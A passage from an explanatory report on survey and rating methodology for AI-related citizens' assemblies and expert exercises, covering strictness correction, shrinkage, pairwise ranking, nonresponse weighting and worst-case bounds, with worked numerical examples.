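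Support for disclosure was 83.1% before the discussion and fell afterwards. Drop-out can't explain the fall, because the same people answered both times and only 11 attendees are missing. But a group with more manual workers and fewer graduates might have discussed the proposal differently and reached another result.

### Does balancing age and region balance interest in AI?

Quotas for age, sex and region give a panel a representative level of interest in AI only if, within each group, interested people are as likely to accept as everyone else. Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people, of whom 20% are keenly interested in AI. If 3% of the interested and 1% of the others accept, the pool has 60 interested people and 80 others, so 43% are interested. If these proportions hold in every age group, sex and region, a panel drawn at random within the quotas will also be about 43% interested,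 even if it matches the census on all three.

Both AI enthusiasts and people who fear losing their jobs to AI may be more likely to accept an invitation, so their views could partly cancel out in an average.

Organisers could set a quota for attitudes to AI in the same way as for education. Some assemblies already balance political opinion. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. Organisers can base political targets on party affiliation, but targets for attitudes to AI would need a good poll, and people interested in AI may also be more willing to answer it.

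A Swiss assembly in November 2025 came closer to allowing such a check. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with researchers at the University of Geneva and Demoscan. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex. The organisers surveyed residents about AI before the assembly met, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports 734 respondents. If the survey went to those 7,000 addresses, about 10% replied.

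If organisers record attitudes before selecting members, and can match the answers to the people selected, they can compare the members' opinions with those of a wider group. This would show whether the step from answering a survey to joining an assembly attracts people with unusual views, but not how the 734 differ from those who never replied. Taiwan's organisers recruited through a survey, so they may have the data for a similar comparison. If the survey asked about attitudes, they could compare the people who attended with the roughly 1,300 who replied but did not attend.

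In 2026, a randomly selected citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, developed guidelines for the local government's use of AI. Its final report, which went to the county council on 8 July, recommended staff training, regular reports and continued public involvement, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. In Germany, *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* describes plans for researchers to monitor an assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia and check it against quality standards.

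Such monitoring could cheaply test the lottery by including two or three questions about AI in the invitation and asking people to answer them even if they do not want to join. Some people who decline would still reply, and comparing their answers with those of people who accept would show whether the latter are unusually worried or enthusiastic.

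## How should ideas be ranked when each rater scores only some of them?

Few raters, whether volunteers or chosen by lottery, have time to score a long list of ideas carefully. Organisers therefore let each person score part of it, and usually rank the ideas by average score. This is fair if every idea gets a similar mix of raters. When raters choose what to score, an idea's average also depends on how strict its raters are and how much they like the subject.

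In this invented example, a lenient and a strict rater each score two ideas:

| | Idea C | Idea D | Idea E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 8 | – | 8 |
| Strict rater | – | 7 | 6 |
| Plain average | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Corrected for strictness | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose one rater scores ideas C and E, and another scores D and E. C gets 8 and D gets 7, so C ranks higher on the plain averages. But the first rater scored E 2 points higher than the second did, which suggests that the first scores 1 point too high and the second 1 point too low. Correcting for this lowers C to 7 and raises D to 8, so D ranks higher.

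The correction relies on one shared idea, E. If the lenient rater simply loved E, the correction is wrong, so a real exercise needs many ideas that several people have scored.

### Estimating strictness

The general model is

score = idea quality + rater strictness + noise

where strictness is the number of points a person adds to every score, negative for a harsh rater. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed this approach for crop trials in 1940, and MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, adapted it to panels that assess research or grant proposals.

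A computer chooses the qualities and strictnesses that make the total squared noise as small as possible. An idea's quality is the average of its scores after subtracting each rater's strictness. A rater's strictness is the average gap between their scores and the qualities of the ideas they scored. Raising every quality by a point and lowering every strictness by a point would fit the scores equally well, so analysts usually set the average strictness to zero.

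The model has a unique solution only if the scores connect all the ideas, meaning that any two ideas are linked by a chain in which each idea shares a rater with the next. If governance experts score only governance proposals and engineers score only technical ones, nobody can tell whether a gap between the two sets of scores reflects the ideas or the raters. One person who scores both kinds connects them, but the comparison then depends on that person's judgement.

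Some panels shift each rater's scores so that every rater has the same average. This penalises good ideas whose raters happened to score only good ideas.

MacKay and colleagues tested the model on simulated scores from 15 assessors for 3,000 items on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per item, plain averages were typically off by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but two or three with the correction. The test favoured the correction because the simulated scores followed the model and assessors varied in strictness as much as items varied in quality.

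The results were less clear on data adapted from a university's grant competition, in which 11 assessors graded 43 proposals, two per proposal. The estimated strictness ranged from −21 to +15 points, and correcting for it replaced four of the top ten proposals. But the model estimated 43 qualities and 11 strictnesses from only 86 scores. A statistical comparison could not show which ranking was better, and only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues concluded that organisers need to plan in advance who assesses what.

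Strictness may also be a minor problem compared with real differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the same kind of model to about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference. The variance was 1.28 for the papers' quality, 0.24 for strictness and 1.27 for each reviewer's opinion of a paper. Strictness accounted for about a twelfth of the variation in scores, and individual opinion for almost half. With three reviewers, even a perfect correction for strictness would reduce the average squared error of a paper's mean score only from 0.50 to 0.42. Adding a fourth reviewer without correcting for strictness would reduce it to 0.38.

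Small errors can still matter near a cut-off. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of this year's decisions at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one step (2 points on a 10-point scale).

The model also assumes that people are equally strict on every subject. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that ICLR papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Reviewers in some fields may be harsher, but papers with equal scores may also differ in quality. The finding is still a reason for caution when comparing scores from separate groups of specialists, such as the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study, who rated only risks they said they knew about.

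A similar problem arises when an organiser wants to rank forecasters who answer different questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that forecasters who choose their own questions can get better accuracy scores by picking easy ones. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). A panel such as LEAP, where some members skip questions, would need a similar correction to identify its best forecasters.

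### Ideas with few scores

Even if every rater were equally strict, ideas with few scores would tend to end up at the top or bottom of the ranking, because chance affects their averages more. The typical error of an average is σ/√*n*, where σ is the spread of individual scores and *n* is their number. If σ is 2 points, an average of 3 scores is typically off by 1.15 points and an average of 30 scores by 0.37.

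*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) shows this effect with reading results from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools made up 12% of the top 50 but also 18% of the bottom 50. Wainer argues that philanthropists who overlooked this variation spent more than a billion dollars promoting smaller schools.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each average towards the average of all ideas, and pulls harder when there are few scores:

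shrunken score = (*n* × idea's average + *k* × overall average) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is σ² divided by τ², where τ is the spread of true quality between ideas. The formula in effect adds *k* imaginary raters who each give the idea an average score. With σ = 2 and τ = 1, *k* is 4. If the overall average is 5:

| | Scores | Average | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea F | 3 | 8.0 | (3 × 8 + 4 × 5) / 7 = 6.3 |
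| Idea G | 30 | 7.5 | (30 × 7.5 + 4 × 5) / 34 = 7.2 |

Idea G overtakes idea F because 30 people's enthusiasm is better evidence than three people's. O'Brien and colleagues' survey of AI safety research might have benefited from a similar correction for the number of raters, since only three people had rated the importance of its top area.

Shrinkage can make items with few ratings too unlikely to rank near the top. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) shows this with measurements of radon gas in American homes. Counties with fewer than about six measurements were too likely to rank among the highest on raw averages, but too unlikely to do so after shrinkage. Similarly, a brilliant idea that only three people scored would have little chance of reaching the top ten after shrinkage.

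Their solution is to draw many sets of plausible true values for the ideas and rank each set. An organiser could then report how often each idea reaches the top ten. In the example, F would beat G in about 13% of the draws, which might justify getting F more raters before dropping it.

Gelman and Price also assume that the number of measurements is unrelated to the true value. That is doubtful when raters choose which ideas to score, because promising ideas may attract more raters. Shrinkage also can't account for an idea's three raters being friends of the person who proposed it.

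### Comparing two ideas at a time

Organisers can avoid the problem of strictness by asking people which of two ideas is better. A harsh rater and a generous one can give the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking by giving each idea a strength, so that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has strength 6, B has 2 and C has 1, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. The model then implies that A would beat C 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

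As when adjusting for raters' strictness, a chain of comparisons must connect all the ideas. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that the model's scores cannot otherwise be uniquely determined. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that accuracy also depends on which pairs people compare. If 50 ideas form a single chain, the estimated difference between the first and last idea combines the errors of 49 links. Pairwise choices show only which idea people prefer, so they cannot reveal that every idea on the list is poor.

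Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, combined paired comparison with idea collection. On their website, All Our Ideas, visitors see two random ideas, choose one, then get another pair, for as long as they like. At any point they can propose an idea, which later visitors will see if the organiser approves it. The site shows pairs with few votes more often, so that new ideas can catch up.

The New York mayor's office used the site in 2010 and 2011 to ask how to make the city greener, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used it to ask about priorities for education.

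| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from the organiser at the start | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas proposed by respondents | 464 | 534 |
| Respondents' ideas the organiser approved | 244 | 231 |
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Respondents' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

Respondents' ideas dominated the top tens mainly because there were so many of them. They made up 91% of the final list in New York and 81% at the OECD, so ten ideas drawn at random would have included about nine from respondents in New York and eight at the OECD. On average they scored lower than the organisers' ideas, but their scores varied more. Still, a survey limited to the organisers' own lists would have missed most of the top ideas. New York's top idea was to ban fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, and another that scored highly was to let ships in port plug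 into the electricity grid.

An idea's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another randomly chosen idea. The website estimates this as (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2), much like the formula Polis applies within each group. With this quick method, a person who casts 100 votes has 100 times the influence of a person who casts one. Salganik and Levy's full model estimates what every respondent thinks of every idea. That means estimating about 375,000 opinions from some 30,000 votes, so the model has to infer most of them from other people's answers. The two methods gave very similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.95.

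The full model can give wrong estimates if frequent voters have unusual tastes. In a hypothetical example from Salganik and Levy, vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates bicycles, and vegans vote more. The model would then overestimate how much the people who never saw a proposal for bike racks would like it. Ideas submitted late have a similar problem, since only later visitors can vote on them.

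Random pairs also make the results harder to manipulate, because people cannot choose which ideas they see. In an earlier wiki survey, one respondent kept clicking "I can't decide" until their favourite appeared. The analysis now ignores any vote cast immediately after that answer. Neither case study used a random sample, so their rankings represent only the people who visited the site. Researchers can replicate and extend the analysis with Salganik's *Wiki Surveys* data release (2026).

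### Ideas that raters avoid

If people skip ideas they dislike, the missing scores would have been lower than the recorded ones. Researchers have studied this problem closely in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or songs, because users mostly rate what they like.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked users of Yahoo's internet radio to rate ten randomly chosen songs, and compared the results with the ratings users had given by choice. High ratings were many times more common among the songs people had chosen to rate. The team estimated that a song had a 22.5% chance of getting a rating from someone who would give it five stars, and a 1.4% chance from someone who would give it one. (The radio also played people more of what they liked, so these figures partly reflect which songs they heard.)

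Suppose 5,000 listeners would give a song five stars and 5,000 would give it one. If 22.5% of the fans and 1.4% of the critics rate it, the song gets 1,125 five-star ratings and 70 one-star ratings, so its average is 4.8 instead of 3. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct such averages by weighting each rating by 1 divided by its probability of appearing. Each fan then counts 4.4 times (1 / 0.225) and each critic 71 times (1 / 0.014), which restores 5,000 on each side and an average of 3.

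The method assumes that every person has some chance of rating every item. If none of an idea's opponents scores it, there is no critical rating to count 71 times. The organiser must also know each person's chance of rating each item, which requires either a small random sample of ratings or recorded traits that explain which items people rate. And when one critic stands for 71 people, an unusual critic can move the average a long way.

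In tests on real data, the method reduced the average error in predicting users' ratings by 30% on the Yahoo songs, where the probabilities came from a small random sample. The reduction was about 7% on a set of coat ratings, where Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from traits such as age, gender and coat type. The two sets differ in other ways too, but Marlin and colleagues also found a large benefit from random ratings. A model that took its probabilities from the random ratings of 400 users cut the error by over 40%, while versions that learned them mostly from ratings people chose to give did much less well.

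*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that random ratings are expensive, and foresight exercises have far fewer ratings than a music service. These exercises also can't reuse the probabilities from music, because people may have the opposite habit when they rate ideas about AI. Some will seek out a proposal they hate to vote it down, as one LessWrong voter did with −30 points, while others will skip subjects they know little about. An organiser who wants to let people choose could ask everyone to score five ideas of their choice and then three picked at random. Comparing the two sets would show how skewed the chosen scores are.

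### Assigning ideas at random

Assigning every idea at random, as Barnett and colleagues did with their 86 raters, is simpler. Strict and lenient people, and fans and critics of a subject, then have the same chance of scoring any given idea. If 100 raters each score 10 of 50 ideas, and the organiser spreads the scores evenly, each idea gets 20 scores. If strictness varied as much as it did at NeurIPS, differences between raters would typically move an idea's average by only 0.11 points (√0.24 / √20). Any two raters would share two ideas on average, so shared raters would almost certainly link all the ideas, and the organiser could correct for strictness as well.

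The drawback of assigning raters at random is that people must judge ideas outside their field. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied a workshop and a large AI conference that had added some randomness to their reviewer assignments to prevent fraud. The randomness reduced review quality only marginally. But the study also found that matching papers more closely to reviewers' expertise improved the reviews, so its results do not justify ignoring expertise. A sensible compromise for a list of technical ideas is to draw raters at random from everyone competent to judge each idea, and to have some people score ideas in more than one field.

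Even when ideas are assigned at random, people can still skip some, and if they skip the ones they dislike, the bias returns. Organisers should therefore offer a "don't know" option and publish how often people used it for each idea.

Random assignment also cannot change who agreed to rate. In the earlier example with 2,000 invited people, 60 of the 90 raters were worried about AI, and idea A averaged 7.0 instead of 5.6. If each of the 90 scored a random half of the list, A's expected average would still be 7.0. The strictness model would not help either, because in that model an idea's quality is defined by the opinions of the people who scored it.

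## How much can weighting repair?

An organiser who knows how the raters differ from everyone invited can correct the result by weighting. In the example with 2,000 invited people and 90 raters, each group's weight is its share of the people invited divided by its share of the raters:

| | Raters | Share of invited | Share of raters | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60 | 20% | 66.7% | 0.3 | 18 |
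| Not worried | 30 | 80% | 33.3% | 2.4 | 72 |

Idea A's weighted average is (18 × 8 + 72 × 5) / 90 = 5.6, down from 7.0 and equal to the true average. Idea B still scores 6.0, so it leads again.

### The cost in precision

Thirty people now provide 80% of the result, and each of them counts as much as eight worried raters. One odd answer from this group therefore moves the average a long way. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

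effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 90² / (60 × 0.3² + 30 × 2.4²) = 8,100 / 178.2, or about 45. If scores for another idea have a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to worry, weighting raises the typical error of that idea's average from 0.21 to 0.30 points without removing any bias. For idea A, weighting removes a bias of 1.4 points.

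The effective sample size of 0.73 calculated earlier for the unweighted raters measured their total error, including bias. Kish's formula measures only precision, so its figure of 45 describes the result fairly only if the weights have removed the bias.

Weighting loses more precision when a group is underrepresented than when it is overrepresented by the same amount, as *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out. Suppose staff of AI companies are 20% of the people invited. If they are only 2 of 100 raters, they are underrepresented by 18 percentage points, each of the two counts ten times, and the effective sample size is 38. If they are 38 of the 100, they are overrepresented by 18 points, and the effective sample size is 88.

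Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show that Kish's formula can overstate how much weighting increases the variance when the trait used for weighting predicts the answers. In the example, everyone in a group gives idea A the same score, so its weighted average is 5.6 whichever worried and unworried people take part.

### What each method needs

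The calculation above is post-stratification. The organiser sorts people into cells and weights each cell to its known size, which requires a known total for every combination of traits. With an invitation list, this amounts to weighting each rater by 1 divided by the response rate in their cell. The cells quickly become too small as traits are added. Four fields, four regions, two career stages and two types of employer make 64 cells, so 90 raters would average 1.4 per cell. Nobody can weight up an empty cell, so organisers have to merge some cells.

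Raking needs only the total for each trait separately. It matches the raters to one trait, then to the next, and repeats until all the totals fit. Suppose 40% of the people invited work in industry and the rest are academics:

| Weighted number of raters | Worried academics | Worried, in industry | Other academics | Others in industry | Share worried | Share in industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
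| Before weighting | 45 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 28% |
| Matched on worry | 13.5 | 4.5 | 48 | 24 | 20% | 32% |
| Then on employer | 11.9 | 5.7 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 19.5% | 40% |
| Then on worry again | 12.2 | 5.8 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 20% | 40% |

Raking preserves the link between worry and employer that exists among the raters. If worried academics were unusually keen to take part compared with worried people in industry, the totals for worry and for employer will match, but the proportion of worried people within each employer group will still be wrong.

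Propensity weighting estimates each person's probability of taking part, usually with a statistical model, and weights each participant by 1 divided by that probability. It can use many traits at once, including continuous ones such as citation counts. It also requires information about people who did not take part, some of which an invitation list can provide. An open consultation has no such list, so analysts compare the volunteers with a random sample of the population who answered the same background questions.

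Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) instead predicts the score that each type of person would give, then averages these predictions, weighted by the number of people of each type in the population. For small groups the model relies partly on similar people, just as shrinkage pulls ideas with few scores towards the average. If the only senior industry researcher from Asia among the raters gives an idea 9, the model predicts 6 from similar raters, and that prediction counts as much as four raters, the estimate for the group is (9 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 6.6.

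MRP can use finer categories than raking. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) compares the two methods on American surveys. For raking, it merged the states into four regions, following a rule that each category should contain at least 5% of respondents. But MRP needs a separate model for every question, which is a lot of work for a list of 50 ideas.

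MRP also normally requires knowing how many people have each combination of traits. An organiser with an invitation list can count them, but for the general public the figures may not exist. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes estimating these counts by raking survey data to the separate totals for each trait. In a Swiss test, the resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with referendum results. The correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten points too high, however, so it does not rule out a constant error.

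### Using what the leavers said

In an exercise with an idea stage and a rating stage, some invited people never enter, and some who enter don't return to rate. Each loss needs its own propensity model. The model for entry can use only what the invitation list records, but the model for return can also use everything people said in the idea stage. Those answers are usually the best predictors available, because they concern the same subject and the organiser has them even for people who left.

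Suppose the list in the example does not record who is worried, but the organiser asks all 300 entrants. Half of the 120 worried entrants return to rate the ideas, and so do one in six of the other 180. Weights of 2 and 6 then restore the mix of entrants:

(60 × 2 × 8 + 30 × 6 × 5) / 300 = 6.2

This removes 0.8 of the 1.4 points of bias. The other 0.6 arose when people decided whether to enter, before anyone had asked them any questions. If the list had recorded worry, the organiser could have multiplied the two probabilities. Each worried rater would then count for 1 / (0.3 × 0.5) = 6.7 people and each of the others for 53.3, and the average would return to 5.6.

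Organisers can test such weights on the earlier answers. *Evaluating Probability and Nonprobability Online Panels* describes such a test in Slovenia, where about 40% of people interviewed for the European Social Survey later joined an online panel. The researchers weighted the joiners' interview answers and compared them with those of everyone interviewed. The organiser of a Delphi study could do the same with first-round scores. If the weighted scores of those who stayed still differ from the scores of the whole first round, the weights have not repaired the loss.

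### The assumption they share

All these methods assume that, within each weighted group, the people who took part resemble the people who did not. When this is true, statisticians call the missing answers "missing at random". The assumption holds in the example because every worried person gives idea A the same score. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (2024) describes a case where it would fail. If people with little trust in others are less likely to answer polls and more likely to support Donald Trump, a poll that does not measure trust will underestimate his support even after weighting.

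Weighting on the wrong trait can leave the bias untouched. Suppose the organiser knows only people's ages. Half of the people invited are under 40, but 60 of the 90 raters are. Age has no connection with worry, so two-thirds of the raters are worried in both age groups:

| | Raters | Worried | Weight | Weighted number | Mean for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.75 | 45 | 7.0 |
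| 40 and over | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 45 | 7.0 |
| All | 90 | 60 | – | 90 | 7.0 |

The weighted raters match the invited people exactly on age, but idea A still averages 7.0, 1.4 too high. The weights also reduced the effective sample size from 90 to 80. A report could truthfully say that the organiser weighted the results to be representative by age, and readers might then trust the ranking more.

Little and Vartivarian describe the general rule. A weighting trait reduces bias only if it is related both to taking part and to the answer:

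| | Unrelated to the answer | Related to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to taking part | No effect | Better precision, same bias |
| Related to taking part | Worse precision, same bias | Less bias, usually better precision |

They advise analysts to look first for traits that predict the answers, then for traits that predict taking part. They also warn that weighting can increase bias. In the age example, suppose 35 of the younger raters and 25 of the older ones were worried. The total would still be 60, but weighting up the older raters would raise idea A's average from 7.0 to 7.1.

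### Tests against known answers

The most thorough comparison of weighting methods is *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that sell samples of volunteers, and compared the answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality government surveys.

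Without weighting, the answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Raking on age, sex, race, education and region reduced this to 7.7 points, and adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity reduced it to 6.3. The best method reached 6.0, removing about 30% of the bias. The methods included matching, which keeps only the volunteers most similar to a target sample, and several combinations of matching, propensity weighting and raking, but not MRP. More complex methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points, so the choice of traits mattered far more than the choice of method. Raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people left the bias after raking at 6.3 points.

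The average covers large differences between subjects. On political engagement, such as whether people had voted, the bias was 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting on demographic traits removed 2.9 points, and adding the political traits cut the bias to 10.6. Questions about AI risk are probably similar, because interest in the subject affects both who answers and what they say. If so, weighting on age and region will do little to reduce the bias, while weighting on a trait close to the subject could do much more.

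In the example, removing 30% of the bias would lower idea A's average from 7.0 to 6.6, still above idea B's 6.0. Weighting would have to remove more than 71% of the bias to rank the two ideas correctly.

Statisticians at Statistics Canada compared how well weighting repairs answers about facts and answers about attitudes (*Survey Methodology*, 2024). In June 2020, 31,415 people who had volunteered for earlier questionnaires on the agency's website answered the same questions as 4,209 members of a panel recruited by random draw. The statisticians weighted the volunteers on eight traits, including education, region and employment. Seven versions of the weighting gave similar results, and the table shows one.

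| | Volunteers | After weighting | Random-draw panel | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university degree | 64.5% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 99% |
| Usually works at a fixed place outside the home | 50.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 96% |
| Worked mostly at home that week | 45.6% | 28.5% | 19.3% | 65% |
| Very concerned about the health risk of large gatherings | 70.0% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 38% |
| Very likely to get a Covid vaccine | 74.2% | 67.9% | 57.3% | 37% |

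The first row was bound to match because education was one of the weighting traits. For the two attitudes, more than 60% of the gap remained after weighting. The panel is an imperfect benchmark because only about 15% of the people selected for it responded, but its members had not volunteered through a government website during a pandemic.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In the most encouraging study, *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) asked 822 Twitter users and a random sample of 1,972 people the same questions. The Twitter users were younger and more liberal. After propensity weighting on demographics, psychological traits, attitudes to technology and political ideology, the two groups agreed on 25 of 27 political attitudes. This is close to the best case for weighting, because the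 weights included ideology, which strongly predicts political attitudes. The test could also have missed gaps of up to about five points, if "agreed" means that no statistically significant difference remained and if weighting halved the effective size of the Twitter sample.

Sen and Lahiri (2026), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, had less success with propensity weighting. They applied it to three volunteer samples that Pew had collected in 2021 and compared it with Pew's own weights on 12 yes/no questions with known answers. The typical error was 7.5 to 11.1 points with propensity weights and 6.9 to 10.2 with Pew's. The propensity model used five demographic traits, while Pew had also weighted on others, such as voter registration, so the difference in error may not be due to the method alone.

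Some of the remaining error in those samples comes from false answers rather than from who took part, and weighting cannot correct it. In Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, an average of 8% of the volunteers answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% of people in panels recruited at random. Many of those volunteers were probably clicking through for the payment. Weighting magnifies false answers when they come from a group given extra weight. With the same weighting method applied to every sample, the average error was 5.8 points for the volunteer samples and 2.6 for the random panels.

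AI may be making opt-in samples less reliable. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites a study that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of responses on most of the online panels it assessed, and in 41% on one. He also lists eight studies in which statistical adjustments did not consistently make volunteer samples more accurate. But *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of the methods, concludes that analysts can account for most of the selection if they have strong predictors.

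Weights that worked in one year can fail in the next. Jackson, Hasanbasri and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of a Random Forest Propensity Adjustment*, studied a yearly poll of newspaper readers that combined volunteers with a random sample. In 2020 the volunteers included more newspaper readers than the usual weights could account for, although the instructions to the companies supplying them had not changed. The combined poll therefore showed a sharp rise in readership, while the random sample alone mostly showed a modest one. Adding a propensity step that took readership into account corrected part of the error, but it reduced the effective sample size of the 2,512 responses from 1,528 with raking alone to 1,134. The same could happen to a yearly survey of AI researchers if a frightening news story changed who replied.

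### What AI exercises could weight on

Organisers can look up traits such as field, type of employer, seniority and region for everyone on a list of AI researchers. Under Little and Vartivarian's rule, the best traits to weight on are those that predict both who responds and what they answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people in industry were much less likely to respond, but their median estimate of extinction risk was the same as that of academics. Weighting by employer type would therefore reduce precision and do little to correct bias on that question. Region is more promising, because researchers in Asia responded less often and gave higher risk estimates.

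None of these traits is as closely related to the subject as people's prior views on AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel went further than most by weighting on ties to Effective Altruism, a rough proxy for those views.

Organisers rarely know the prior views of everyone on a list, because lists usually come from publications and staff pages, and few researchers publish a probability of catastrophe. Signatures on open letters identify some people with strong opinions, but a missing signature may mean disagreement, indifference or an unread email. Organisers could ask everyone on the list for their views, but people who ignore the survey would probably ignore that question too.

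Raking partly avoids this problem because it needs only the raters' own views and the overall share of the field that holds each view. The organiser could take that share from a larger survey that used the same question, but any bias in that survey would pass into the weights. In the example, each 10 percentage points of error in the assumed share of worried people moves idea A's average by 0.3 points. Idea B stays ahead as long as the assumed share is below a third. If the organiser used the 40% found among the entrants, A would be ahead, as it was without weighting.

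Surveys of the general public are easier to weight because censuses and elections provide population totals. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study of Swiss opinion, weighted its samples on age, gender, language region, education and political orientation. Political orientation may be related to views on AI regulation, but no census measures attitudes to AI.

To weight responses, the organiser has to decide whom the result should describe. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of Americans who use AI assistants. Its analysts weighted the sample to the estimated age and education of AI users, because matching it to all adults would have pulled it towards the profile of people who do not use AI. Organisers of expert exercises face a similar choice. Weighting to the invitation list reproduces any gaps in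 the list, such as the omission of researchers who do not publish.

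## What can be done when the missing people differ in ways nobody recorded?

Weighting corrected the result in the example with 90 raters because the organiser knew who was worried about AI. If nobody had recorded that, the organiser would know only that 300 people entered, and that 90 of them came back to rate the ideas and gave idea A an average of 7.0 and idea B 6.0, on a scale from 1 to 10. The missing answers would no longer be "missing at random", and no calculation on the 90 scores alone could correct the result. The organiser would have to accept a vaguer result, collect more data or make an assumption about the people who left.

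### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1989 that an analyst can put limits on a result without assuming anything about the missing people. If all 210 leavers would have given idea A the lowest score, 1, its average among the 300 entrants would be (90 × 7 + 210 × 1) / 300 = 2.8. If they would all have given it the highest score, 10, the average would be 9.1. The true average must lie between these two figures.

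The width of the range is the share of people missing times the length of the scale, here 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 points. Idea B's range runs from 2.5 to 8.8, so we cannot rank the two ideas from these bounds. Bounds are just as unhelpful for the AI Impacts finding that 57.8% of respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. Because 85% of the field is missing, the share for the whole field could be anywhere from about 9% to 94%.

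Bounds are much more useful when few people leave. If a Delphi study scores items from 1 to 9 and loses 5% of its raters, the bounds on each item's mean score are only 0.4 points apart, which is narrow enough to settle many rankings.

Narrowing the range with a mild assumption can produce a range that excludes the true value. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a survey that Norway's statistics agency ran in spring 2020. About 47% of the people invited online took part, and official registers showed the jobs and earnings of everyone invited. Before the pandemic lockdown, 57% of those invited had a job, and the worst-case range was 30% to 83%. The researchers then assumed that non-participants differed from participants in the same direction as did participants who had needed a payment to join. This made the ranges narrower, but they excluded the true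 value for all six outcomes.

### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis calculates how different the leavers would have to be from the raters to overturn the result. Idea A leads by 1.0 point among the 90 raters, so the 210 leavers would have to prefer B by more than 90 / 210 = 0.43 points on average for B to lead overall. If the leavers gave B 6.0, as the raters did, they would have to score A below about 5.6.

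The organiser then judges whether the leavers could plausibly score A that low. Raters gave A 7.0, so the leavers' average would have to be 1.4 points lower, at 5.6, for A to lose its lead. In the example they would give it 5.86, because 60 of them are worried and 150 are not, so A stays narrowly ahead among the entrants. Among all 2,000 people on the invitation list, the tipping point is 5.95. The 1,910 who gave no rating would score A at 5.53 on average, so B wins.

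Calculating a tipping point takes almost no extra work and requires the organiser to say which population the ranking describes. It also shows how fragile a lead is when few people answer. At a response rate of 15%, a one-point lead among those who answered disappears if the other 85% lean the other way by an average of 0.18 points.

The weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as plausible, and organisers may favour their own results. They should publish the tipping point beside the ranking so that readers can disagree. Answers from the idea stage can help in judging what is plausible, because they show how much people in the same exercise tend to differ.

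### Paying a random sample of leavers

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed in 1946 that survey organisers should draw a random sample of the people who had not answered and make a serious effort to reach them. If those people average 5.86 for idea A, the combined average is

0.3 × 7.0 + 0.7 × 5.86 = 6.2

which is the true figure for the entrants. The leavers' average counts for 70% of the result because leavers are 70% of the entrants, however few of them the organiser contacts.

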